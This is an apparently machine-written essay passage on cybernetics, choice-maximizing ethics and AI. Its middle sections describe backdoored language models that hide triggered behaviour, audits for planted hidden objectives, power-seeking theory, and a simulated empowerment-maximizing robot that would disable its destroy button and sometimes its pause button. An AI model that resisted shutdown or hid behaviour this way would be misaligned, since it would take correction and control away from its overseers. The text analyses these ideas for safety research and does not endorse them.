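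Even the condition of fixed randomness is hard to meet in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab report sending a language model the same request 1,000 times with random choice turned off and getting 80 different answers. The server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using it. Batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding and occasionally the next word. When the researchers made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A table of one user's messages would not have revealed the influence of other people's traffic.

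Behavioral testing works fairly well despite the number of possible texts, because a model usually responds similarly to similar texts. It is weakest against the equivalent of the 20-input sequence. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed this behavior, and further safety training did not reliably remove it.

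Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft addressed this problem in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). They found that models with a planted trigger tend to memorize the training examples used to plant it. They got the models to reproduce fragments of those examples, then checked which phrases produced unusual patterns inside the models and in their outputs. This replaces a hopeless search through all possible phrases with a short list of candidates. The method depends on the model having memorized the examples, and it requires access to the model's files, which most users of commercial models don't have.

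Opening a model can also show that its own explanation of how it works is wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the school method of carrying the one. But the researchers' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

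Tests that compare the two approaches give mixed results. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The comparison is small and can't separate the benefit of examining the internals from that of reading the data.

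*AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using 56 models with planted behaviors that the models did not disclose when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that generated many varied questions, and tools for looking inside the models helped less. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator much. So opening the box is most useful when the behavior is rare or the explanation matters. If the behavior is common, good questions are often enough, and they are the only option for people who can't open the box.

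### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster had once tried to predict a very large system from its outputs. In 1960 he published an article in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026." They fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}},$$

where $t$ is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever the time left is cut in half. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the next 8. The formula reaches infinity on the date in the title, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday.

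It was based on a positive feedback loop. Most animals compete with their own kind for food, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at staying alive and grow even faster. The three authors did not expect the number of people to become infinite. They wanted a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat" to keep the population at a chosen level.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
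|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |

The forecast did well for three decades. In 1987 Umpleby pointed out in *Science* that the world's population was still ahead of it. Growth then fell behind the forecast, and when the date arrived there were about 8.3 billion people.

The formula treats humanity as a trivial machine, with the year as the input and the population as the output. It fitted two thousand years of population totals well, but those totals were also consistent with a machine that would later change its behavior, as humanity did when birth rates fell. Anyone who broke the total down by region in 1960 could have seen this change, because it was already far advanced in much of Europe.

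## Von Foerster's rule to increase the number of choices

In 1960 von Foerster wanted a mechanism to hold the world's population at a chosen level. In April 1973 he proposed a rule of conduct with almost the opposite spirit: "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." He called it the ethical imperative and gave it at the end of "On Constructing a Reality," an address to a conference on environmental design in Blacksburg, Virginia.

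### From nerve cells to other people

Most of the address is about the nervous system. A nerve cell signals how strongly it was stimulated but not by what, and the cells of the eye and the tongue send the same kind of pulse. Von Foerster concluded that the brain has to work out a stable world from signals that don't contain one, and that every living thing therefore regulates itself. He reasoned that if I alone decide how I act, I am responsible for what I do.

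This sounds like solipsism, the belief that only oneself is real. Von Foerster replied by imagining a man in a bowler hat who thinks that everyone else is a figment of his imagination. Some of these figments look much like him, and each could equally well think that the man is the figment. Any one of them can hold this belief consistently, but they can't all be right, so von Foerster would reject it. He admitted that logic does not force anyone to reject it, so a person who does has chosen to share a world with others.

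Von Foerster states the rule a few lines later, with no further argument. Sharing a world with other people is a reason to take account of them, but it isn't obvious why that should mean giving them more choices rather than more food or less pain.

### Questions that nothing settles

In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, an address to a congress of family therapists in Paris, von Foerster (1991) tried to fill in the reasoning behind his rule by separating two kinds of question. Arithmetic settles whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, so nobody chooses the answer. Other questions are undecidable in principle, and he held that these are the only ones we can decide. Because nothing compels a particular answer, whoever gives one has chosen it and is responsible for it. In his view, people who say they only obeyed orders are trying to escape this responsibility.

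Some of von Foerster's examples of undecidable questions are poor. He said that the origin of the universe is undecidable because nobody was there to watch, but scientists can study events that nobody saw, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. Radiation left over from a hot early universe is strong evidence against one of the answers he listed, that the universe is in perpetual equilibrium. His other main example is better, because no experiment can determine whether people should regard themselves as spectators of the world or as participants in it.

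People are also responsible for how they handle questions that do have answers. An engineer who never works out whether a bridge will hold can't use the excuse that the laws of mechanics had already determined the answer. Von Foerster's argument explains why nobody can present a choice of values as a finding, but it covers only part of what people are responsible for.

Von Foerster also distinguished ethics from morals. He traced moral codes to people who watch the world from outside and tell others "Thou shalt," and ethics to participants, who can say only "I shall." Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he held that ethics can't be put into words, and he wanted it to run beneath his speech like an underground river.

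That made his own imperative awkward, since it was addressed to everybody. Dodig-Crnkovic (2020), in *The Relation between Future State Maximization and von Foerster’s Ethical Imperative*, quotes von Foerster's later correction from a book of conversations with Bernhard Poerksen. He said he hadn't chosen his words very carefully and should have written, "Heinz, act always as to increase the number of choices." The correction is consistent with his view of ethics, but a rule he gives only to himself is no basis for criticizing institutions, which he had been doing for years.

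### Napoleon's year of birth

Von Foerster's favorite target was the school. In a 1971 address in Boulder, Colorado, he described a child who enters school as a nontrivial machine, whose answers nobody can predict. When a teacher asks for the year of Napoleon's birth, the child is expected to say "1769", and "seven years before the Declaration of Independence" is counted wrong although it is the same year. Von Foerster said that tests measure how far a school has turned its pupils into trivial machines, and that a perfect score shows the pupil will not surprise society. He called questions with known answers illegitimate, an idea he credited to the composer Herbert Brün, and wanted schools to ask questions whose answers nobody knows.

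The complaint about marking is fair, because the second answer shows that the pupil knows how two events are related. But questions with known answers can also help pupils remember what they have read. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke found that students remembered 56 percent of a passage a week later if they had read it once and then tried to recall it, but only 42 percent if they had read it twice. Learning fixed answers can also increase a pupil's choices later, even if it limits them at first. A child who always gives 56 for seven times eight is predictable on that point but can go on to algebra.

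### Ranking menus by size

It also depends on what counts as a choice. The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu examined the simplest possible answer in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990). They asked when one menu of options offers at least as much freedom as another, assumed that such comparisons are transitive, and set three conditions.

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them allows a choice.
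- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The only ranking that meets all three conditions orders menus by their number of options. Given four different options $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the first condition ranks $\{a\}$ and $\{c\}$ equally, so adding $b$ to both makes $\{a,b\}$ rank equally with $\{b,c\}$. It also ranks $\{b\}$ and $\{d\}$ equally, so adding $c$ to both makes $\{b,c\}$ rank equally with $\{c,d\}$. So $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ rank equally, as do any two menus of two options. The second condition ranks two options above one, and adding another option to both sides ranks three above two. The same steps work for menus of any size.

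Taken literally, von Foerster's rule requires a ranking like this, which has the unattractive result that ten dreadful jobs offer more freedom than two excellent ones. Pattanaik and Xu recognized that the third condition is a problem even when the options are equally good. Suppose one traveler can go only by train and another only by blue car. If both are also offered a red car, the ranking still treats them as equally free, though the first can now choose between two ways of traveling and the second only between two colors.

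Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, replied the same year that freedom can't be judged without asking what people value. He found it absurd that three options a person regards as bad, awful and gruesome should give as much freedom as three they regard as good, great and wonderful. Sen rejected the first condition because being stuck with something good differs from being stuck with something terrible in freedom as well as comfort.

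The problem with Sen's reply is that somebody has to decide which options are valuable. If a government does so, it can remove options it considers worthless and report that nobody has lost any freedom. Pattanaik and Xu offered a compromise in 1998, in which an option counts only if a reasonable person might prefer it. Ten dreadful jobs then add little, while an unusual career that few people want still counts. The compromise depends heavily on what "reasonable" means, but it is probably the best way to defend the rule against the example of the ten jobs.

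### Promises

A person following the rule has good reason to make promises that add options for both sides, even though making a promise means giving up an option. A borrower who promises to repay a loan gives up the option of keeping the money, but without the promise nobody would have made the loan. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling observed that the law gives companies the right to be sued, which lets them make promises other people will trust.

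Von Foerster's rule doesn't always give a reason to keep a promise. Once a borrower has the money, repaying it removes an option. A borrower who wants to borrow again will still repay, but keeping some promises creates no later choices. Suppose a man promises a dying friend to tend her garden and tells nobody. After her death, keeping the promise gives no one any more choices, and breaking it would free his weekends. Most people think it still binds him. The rule doesn't explain why, so it can't be the whole of ethics.

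The word "always" creates a related problem, because options are useful because people eventually take one, and taking one usually closes off others. Someone who followed the rule literally would, for example, save money and never spend it. Bateson valued unused room as protection against shocks, so he at least had a reason to stop adding to it once there was enough.

### Empowerment on a grid

Computer scientists who knew nothing of these puzzles, or ignored them, found a way to put a number on choices. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment in a 2005 paper of that name as a measure, in bits, of how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense:

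$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is what it senses afterward. The quantity $I(A;S')$ is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about $S'$. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, $p(a)$, and empowerment is its largest value over all possible $p(a)$. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It is the most information the agent could send to its later self if it could communicate only by acting.

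Suppose an agent on a square grid senses its position and has five moves: north, south, east, west and staying put. Each move leads to a definite cell, so the capacity is $\log_2$ of the number of different cells the agent can reach. Away from the walls, this is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two moves run into a wall and have the same result as staying put, so the agent can reach only three cells and the capacity falls to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.

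| Position | Cells reachable in one move | Bits | Cells reachable in two moves | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

If the floor is so slippery that every move sends the agent to one of the same five cells at random, the agent can still reach five cells, but its empowerment is zero because its action makes no difference to where it lands. Empowerment measures how much the agent controls what happens, which is an improvement on counting what might happen. But like the ranking by size, it ignores whether an outcome is good or bad, so a cell with food in it counts the same as a cell on fire.

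### Agents that keep their futures open

A related method, future state maximization, uses such counts to choose an agent's moves. Before each move, the agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate possible futures for a fixed number of steps. It then takes the move that leaves the greatest variety of futures open. On the grid, such an agent moves from the corner to the wall and then to the open floor.

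*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an early version by Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer. In it, a system drawn toward a wider range of future paths keeps a pendulum balanced upright, because more movements are possible from there. In later simulations, each agent tried to keep as many different views of its surroundings available as possible. The agents moved as a flock, though nobody had programmed them to follow one another.

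In a 2020 article, *Foresight Rather than Hindsight?*, Hannes Hornischer and three colleagues proposed this method, future state maximization, as a computational interpretation of von Foerster's ethical imperative. Their cases included a bacterium. Experiments of this kind can show that sensible-looking behavior needs neither a reward for reaching a particular goal nor a record of past successes, but they can't show that the behavior is ethical. The commentaries on the article mostly concerned this limitation.

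Dodig-Crnkovic objected that a program that maximizes future states leaves out dialogue. In the Paris address, ethics becomes apparent through conversation, in which a speaker reaches out to another person. For Dodig-Crnkovic, people have to work out shared values in this way before anyone can say which of many choices are good. This is close to Sen's objection, with conversation in place of a theory of value. Dodig-Crnkovic also pointed out that freedom to explore inside a model doesn't guarantee a solution to the problem being modeled. Simulations of Covid-19 were useful because of their connection to the epidemic, regardless of how many futures they contained.

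*Control and Behavior*, another commentary, accepted a similarity but called it a computational overlap. Hornischer, Plakolb and colleagues (2020) discussed whether the method and the imperative are compatible in *Authors' Response FSX Models and Their Building Blocks*. Overlap seems the better word, because von Foerster spoke in his address of a person taking responsibility for a choice, which a bacterium swimming toward open water does not do.

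*Foresight AND Hindsight* (2021) raises a different objection, using an image from the philosopher Ernst von Glasersfeld. Living things face reality like a burglar in a castle, who needs the right key, rather than more choices, to reach the booty. The image partly undermines the objection, because the burglar wants the key to open rooms that were out of reach. An agent following von Foerster's rule would therefore look for the key if it planned far enough ahead, but would miss it if it looked only one step ahead.

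### An agent that counts its own options

Von Foerster's rule doesn't specify whose choices should increase, and the answer matters a great deal for a powerful machine. Suppose a second agent on the grid stands next to the first and blocks one of its moves. The first agent then has 2 bits of empowerment, but would have 2.32 if the second disappeared. An agent that cares only about its own options therefore has a small reason to get rid of its neighbor. It has a much stronger reason to avoid being switched off, since a machine that can do nothing has only one possible future and $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of empowerment.

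The problem also arises for machines with ordinary goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a class of simplified environments, most goals make it best to keep options open, which often means staying switched on. A machine that competes with others also has a reason to reduce their options. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a program for the board game Othello that played much better once its author had it count its own available moves and subtract its opponent's. This is harmless in Othello, but an AI system that treated people as opponents would have the same reason to limit their choices.

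In 1971 von Foerster hoped that society would one day discover that "A is better off when B is better off." He called this the most utopian of three discoveries. It hardly matters whose choices one counts where this is true, but it is false on a crowded grid.

### An agent that counts people's options

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham tried the other answer. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective for a robot that tries to increase what people can achieve, without guessing what they actually want. It measures one person's power, in the simplest setting, as

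$$W = \log_2 \sum_g V_g^2,$$

where $V_g$ is the probability that the person would reach goal $g$ if they had that goal. A person who can choose among $k$ goals and be sure of reaching any of them has $\log_2 k$ bits, as an agent on the grid would. Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose only between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes, has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$.

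The measure also allows for mistakes. Suppose a person picks the option they want from a menu of $k$ options with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 2$, power changes with the length of the menu as follows.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the one they want | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
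| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

The best length is about $e^\beta - 1$, or roughly six here. A longer menu leaves this person with less real choice, so a robot using the measure would not just keep adding options. But the model assumes that every extra option is equally likely to cause a mistake. People who can search or sort a long menu would do better than the figures in the table.

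The 2025 design combines several people's power by adding up $2^{-W}$ for everyone and trying to keep the total low, which protects those who have little. If two people have two options each, the total is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Leaving one of them with a single option raises that person's share to 1, and no gain to the other can restore the original total. With three people, the protection can fail. The total starts at 1.5, and if one person loses their choice while the other two go from two options to five, it falls to $1 + \tfrac15 + \tfrac15 = 1.4$, so the robot would choose this trade.

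In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) strengthen the protection by replacing $2^{-W}$ with $2^{-\xi W}$. No gain to $n$ other people who have one bit each can then make up for taking away a person's last binary choice, as long as $n \le 2^\xi - 1$. This limit is about a million people when $\xi$ is 20 and exceeds the world's population when $\xi$ is 33. At such settings, though, the robot would almost ignore everyone except the least powerful.

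### Keys, commands and off switches

The 2025 paper tested the idea in a small simulated world. A locked door that the human could not open stood between the human and a green square. The square was the human's goal, but the robot did not know this and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, because opening the door gave the human more places to go. The test is a proof of concept with one robot and one human, and it leaves out the conflicts between people that make the subject hard.

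The rest of the evidence in the two papers is mathematical. The 2026 paper includes a calculation of when a robot should ask someone to confirm a command. Suppose people give the wrong command 10 percent of the time and lose 1 percent of the value of a result for every step they wait. If the robot obeys at once, the discounted chance that they get what they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly, so the robot asks once.

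Heitzig and Potham also found that such a robot would make binding promises when it could. A promise reduces the robot's own options, but it lets people know how the robot will respond to a command and plan accordingly. This resolves the puzzle about promises for a machine whose own choices aren't counted.

Evan Ellis and colleagues took a similar approach in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), teaching a language model to complete the predictable parts of a program and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer. The 18 participants in a study preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. But in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Claire Yang and colleagues put a second person into a grid world and found that a robot that increased one person's empowerment could sharply reduce the other's. This danger of helping a single user is one reason to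 add up power across everybody.

Adding it up does not remove every danger. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly. It might also gain power faster than people do, even if it shares all its research with them, because it could be the only one able to understand some of it. And errors in its model of the world could make its actions seem helpful when they aren't.

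In the most serious case, the robot can disable either of two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Under most of the conditions Heitzig and Potham considered, it would disable the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end the help it gives. It would usually leave the pause button working, but not if it thought people were too likely to use either button or that its help made too large a difference to them.

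Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, since the robot resists only when resisting increases people's power by its own measure. But people need the destroy button most when that measure or the robot's model is wrong, and the robot would use both to decide whether to leave the button on. They suggest making the robot assume a small probability that it will one day start acting at random or reducing people's power. If that probability were large enough, the robot would have a reason to keep the button working, but someone other than the robot would have to set it.

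## Autopoiesis and the 1986 critique of artificial intelligence

In 1968 the biologist Humberto Maturana accepted an invitation to von Foerster's laboratory in Illinois. Medical students in Santiago kept asking him what had begun when life began and had stayed the same ever since, and his research on pigeons' eyes had made him doubt that seeing gives an animal a picture of the world. He came to think that the questions about life and perception had the same answer. In the 1980s Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired programs in artificial intelligence, drew on that answer to argue that computers cannot understand language.

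### Living things as their own product

Randall Beer points out in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists usually define life by its ingredients or by a list of typical features, such as growth and reproduction. Maturana had tried such lists in his lectures and given up, because nobody could tell whether a list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was.

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define life by how its parts are related. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components keep regenerating the network and form the boundary that makes it a distinct thing. In a cell, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A car doesn't qualify, because a factory makes its parts. A crystal doesn't either, because its atoms sit in a fixed arrangement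 without producing one another. Maturana and Varela call autopoietic systems homeostatic, but what they keep constant is their own organization, so a cell can replace nearly all its molecules and still be the same cell.

Maturana and Varela left purpose out of their definition of autopoiesis. In their view, a purpose is part of an observer's description of a machine in its surroundings. This is close to Pask's answer to the question that the 1943 paper on purpose left open.

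Their definition gives an organism a sharp boundary, whereas Bateson let the observer choose a system's boundary to suit the inquiry. Guddemi notes that Maturana therefore refused to treat societies and ecosystems, whose boundaries are vague, as fully autopoietic. But Stafford Beer, the British management theorist who wrote a preface to the work, argued that many institutions meet the definition and are therefore alive, so a new law or even a revolution is only one more disturbance for them to adapt to. He added that a country can't fully become socialist while an autopoietic international capitalism surrounds it.

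This is a stronger case against deliberate reform than Bateson's, but the definition gives it little support. A hospital does not produce its nurses, who come from families and nursing schools. Institutions can also end by decree instead of adapting, as the state of Prussia did when the Allies abolished it in 1947.

### A membrane on a grid

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the definition with a computer simulation. Ricardo Uribe, the later keeper of Ashby's box, wrote the program at von Foerster's laboratory. Particles called substrate wander at random over a square grid that also holds a few catalysts. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, describes the rules, which are roughly these:

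- Substrate next to a catalyst turns into a new kind of particle, a link.
- Links bond to one another and form chains.
- Links eventually decay.
- Substrate passes through a chain easily, loose links hardly ever, and catalysts never.

Sometimes a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst. Substrate drifts in, the catalyst turns it into links, and the links can't get out. When part of the ring decays, a loose link from inside can drift into the gap and close it. None of the rules above specifies a membrane or its repair.

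The ring survives only if repairs are quick. Suppose it has 16 links and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of decaying at every step. A gap then opens about every 63 steps. If a gap takes 5 steps to fill, the chance that another link decays in the meantime is about 7 percent. If it takes 100 steps, the chance is about 78 percent, and the ring will probably fall apart.

Two decades later Barry McMullin, an Irish engineer, tried to rebuild the program and found significant discrepancies between the published algorithm and results (McMullin 1997). McMullin and Varela (1997) then showed that the ring depends on a further rule, "chain-based bond inhibition," which the 1974 paper had not described. The rule stops loose links near a chain from bonding with each other. Without it, the links clump together inside the ring and too few remain free to fill a gap. McMullin and Varela rediscovered the rule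 only by reading unpublished code for an early version of the program.

The ring does repair itself once the missing rule is restored, so the omission was more a reporting error than a flaw in the idea. A bigger weakness is that the catalyst never wears out and nothing in the ring makes it, even though by Maturana and Varela's own definition the network should produce the components it depends on. Chemists have since come closer to a physical example. Varela cites work by Pier Luigi Luisi's group on tiny droplets of water in which a reaction makes more of the soap-like molecules that form the droplet's boundary.

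### Fitting the world without picturing it

Maturana's other question came from the laboratory. In a 1959 paper on frogs, he and three colleagues had described cells in the eye as detectors of features in the outside world. This approach failed when he turned to color vision in the 1960s, because very different mixtures of light can produce the same experience of color. For example, if a red lamp and a white lamp shine on a wall, a hand that blocks the red lamp casts a shadow that looks blue-green, although only white light falls there. Maturana's group had more success when they compared activity in the retina with the colors people reported seeing.

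He concluded that the nervous system is a closed network. The world can trigger changes in it, but its own structure determines what those changes are. He also held that nothing in the network's operation distinguishes perception from hallucination.

The evidence on color does not require so strong a conclusion. A lemon looks yellow both at noon and under a lamp, although it reflects quite different light, because the visual system partly corrects for the lighting. Color is therefore a better guide to the lemon than to the light reaching the eye. People can also often tell a hallucinated cup from a real one by reaching for it. Maturana mentioned experiments from the 1940s in which researchers rotated a salamander's eye. The animal then snaps in the wrong direction and never learns to correct itself. This shows that its behavior follows its own wiring, but the wiring must normally match the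 world, since a salamander that always misses will starve.

Maturana explains the match between an organism and its environment through structural coupling, a history of repeated interactions in which a system and its surroundings change each other until they fit. Similarly, a new shoe stretches and the foot grows calluses until the two fit, though neither contains a picture of the other. Maturana therefore asked how an organism comes to have a structure that works in its environment, instead of how it gets information about that environment.

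Varela adds that this structure determines what matters to an organism. Sugar dissolved in water is just a chemical until a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to stay alive. Varela distinguishes the environment an observer describes from the organism's world, which contains only what matters to its survival. This resembles Bateson's complaint that purpose selects what people notice, but it applies to every living thing, including those that do no damage, so a partial view can't be what is wrong with conscious purpose.

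### Winograd changes his mind

Around 1970, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed instructions about a simulated table of colored blocks. If someone told it to pick up a big red block, it first moved whatever was on top, and it could later give the reason for doing so. This worked because Winograd had defined every object, property and action in the program's small world, but nobody found a good way to do the same for the world outside.

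Fernando Flores came to the subject from Allende's government, where as a young official he had brought Stafford Beer to Chile to help manage the state-owned industries. The project's telex machines proved more useful than its computer model of the economy. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the machines to find out where goods were short and which trucks were still running. After the 1973 coup, the new regime imprisoned Flores for three years. He then went to California, where he met Winograd.

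Winograd and Flores (1986), in *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, criticize what they call the rationalistic tradition. People working in this tradition describe a situation as a set of objects with definite properties, find general rules about them, and apply the rules logically to decide what to do. Where Bateson objected that this sort of reasoning leaves out loops, Winograd and Flores objected that it leaves out the background that gives the objects their meaning. In one of their examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. The water is in the cells of an eggplant, so the answer is literally true but doesn't help someone who is thirsty.

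Winograd and Flores took their account of this background from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people act in the world before they reflect on it. A carpenter focuses on the nail and the board, and notices the hammer only when its head comes loose. Winograd and Flores call such a moment a breakdown. (McMullin discovered the missing rule in the 1974 simulation in much this way.) Because only breakdowns reveal the background, and each reveals only part of it, Winograd and Flores conclude that "our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit."

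Maturana gave Winograd and Flores a reason to think that giving a program more facts would not help. If cognition is a fit with the environment that an organism reaches through its history, a programmer can't supply it by adding representations.

Winograd and Flores took their account of language from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who studied what people do by speaking. "It's cold in here" describes the temperature, but a master who says it to a servant is asking for a fire. A person who says "I'll be there at six" takes on an obligation. Winograd and Flores argued that speaking a language means taking part in a web of such commitments, and that a program can't do so because nobody can hold it responsible. It can only pass on the commitments of the people who made it. Holt had come to a similar view of machines.

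Winograd and Flores wrote that they wanted to dissolve questions like "Can computers understand language?" rather than solve them, but in practice they answered this one no. They argued that designers should stop trying to imitate human understanding and build tools that help people talk to one another. Designers should also expect breakdowns they can't list in advance and leave people a way to recover from them. This advice is more useful than most of Bateson's remedies because it is meant for planners who see only part of a system, and it gives them a way to deal with that limit.

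### The reviews

In 1987 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of the book, along with a reply. One of the reviews was *T. Winograd and F. Flores, Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Stefik and Bobrow, 1987). Daniel Bobrow knew the subject well because he and Winograd had designed a computer language for representing knowledge in the 1970s.

William Clancey, who had built programs to teach medical diagnosis, subtitled his review "a favorable interpretation." He accepted that a program contains only the objects and properties that somebody selected beforehand, and cannot go beyond them when they prove inadequate. But he thought Winograd and Flores understated how much people use representations when they stop to reflect before acting, and ignored the practical benefits of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists.

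Winograd and Flores (1987) answered the reviewers in a single response, *On "Understanding Computers and Cognition"*. According to its notes, they used their own theory to explain why the reviewers had read the same book so differently, since readers interpret a text from different backgrounds. That is probably true, but it would explain any disagreement equally well, including one in which the critics were right. Clancey's point about reflection needed a separate answer, since a carpenter whose hammer breaks may well draw a sketch before making a new handle.

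### The Coordinator

These ideas led to an office message system called The Coordinator, which Flores's company Action Technologies sold for personal computers. Winograd (1987), in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, explains that a user writing to a colleague first chose a message type, such as a request or an offer. The user then entered the text and three optional dates: when the colleague should reply, when the work should be finished, and when to send a reminder.

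From then on the program kept track of where the conversation stood. Suppose Ana asks Ben for a sales report.

| What has just happened | Main next moves |
|---|---|
| Ana sends the request | Ben promises, declines or makes a counter-offer |
| Ben makes a counter-offer | Ana accepts it, cancels the request or makes another offer |
| Ben promises | Ben reports that he has finished, or cancels his promise |
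| Ben reports that he has finished | Ana says she is satisfied, which closes the conversation, or says the work isn't done, which returns Ben to his promise |

Once Ben has promised, the program removes "Decline" from his menu. In von Foerster's terms, the program is a small nontrivial machine, because its menu depends on earlier moves. It can also list every conversation in which someone is waiting for Ben and, separately, everything he has promised to do.

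The Coordinator did not interpret the text of messages. A request could be the single word "Noon?" if two colleagues often had lunch together. People interpreted the messages themselves and gave the program only a label for the kind of move they were making. Winograd and Flores had thus built a system of definite categories and rules, but they applied it only to these labels and left the meaning to the users.

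Winograd also used a study of a Norwegian hospital ward to show what designers miss when they look only at the flow of information. After the morning's medicines, two nurses compared their papers patient by patient. On one fairly quiet day this took almost four hours, mostly because of interruptions and waiting for documents. The paperwork took at most thirty minutes, and only a small part of that went to updating and comparing records. The nurses spent the rest of the half hour on short conversations that the records prompted, in which they settled inconsistencies, changed some medicines and remembered a test that someone had forgotten.

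An engineer could easily replace this copying and checking with a shared database, but the conversations might disappear too. Updating the records is a good example of what Bateson called an arc, the visible part of a loop whose other parts catch mistakes. Nobody installed such a system on the ward, so the loss is a prediction. A database might also have saved the nurses hours of waiting, some of which they could have spent talking about patients.

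### Discipline or bookkeeping

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, thought The Coordinator would treat office workers roughly as Winograd and Flores had accused others of treating language. *Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993) argues that people work out what they mean as they talk, partly from how the listener responds. If so, having to choose a label beforehand pushes the writer into one of the available types rather than revealing an intention that was already there. The program also keeps a record that colleagues and managers can later use to hold a person to account.

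Suchman compared this to the military drill that the philosopher Michel Foucault described. She contrasted it with teenage hot-rodders, who invented their own categories for drivers and cars instead of using the ones adults gave them. She also cited field reports that users of The Coordinator adopted some features and ignored others. She suggested that its success may have owed less to the theory than to how easily people could work around it.

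Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather's small business. At first his grandfather paid for goods out of his pocket and put the takings back in it. As the business grew, he needed proper accounts, and they had to follow rules that other people understood. Winograd wrote that bookkeeping is also a discipline, but that large numbers of strangers could not do business together without it. He thought explicit promises likewise helped people work together in organizations too large for everyone to talk face to face.

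Winograd conceded that no representation captures everything that matters to people in a situation, and that those who do the work must help design the categories. He also reported that such systems had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than for a group of researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. People who had struggled with paper forms tended to welcome explicit structure, while those who had been writing freely tended to resent it.

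In her rejoinder, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepted that general categories can be useful, but was concerned with who chooses them and for whom. She thought The Coordinator's designers had presented a manager's view of what was wrong with an office as a universal fact about communication.

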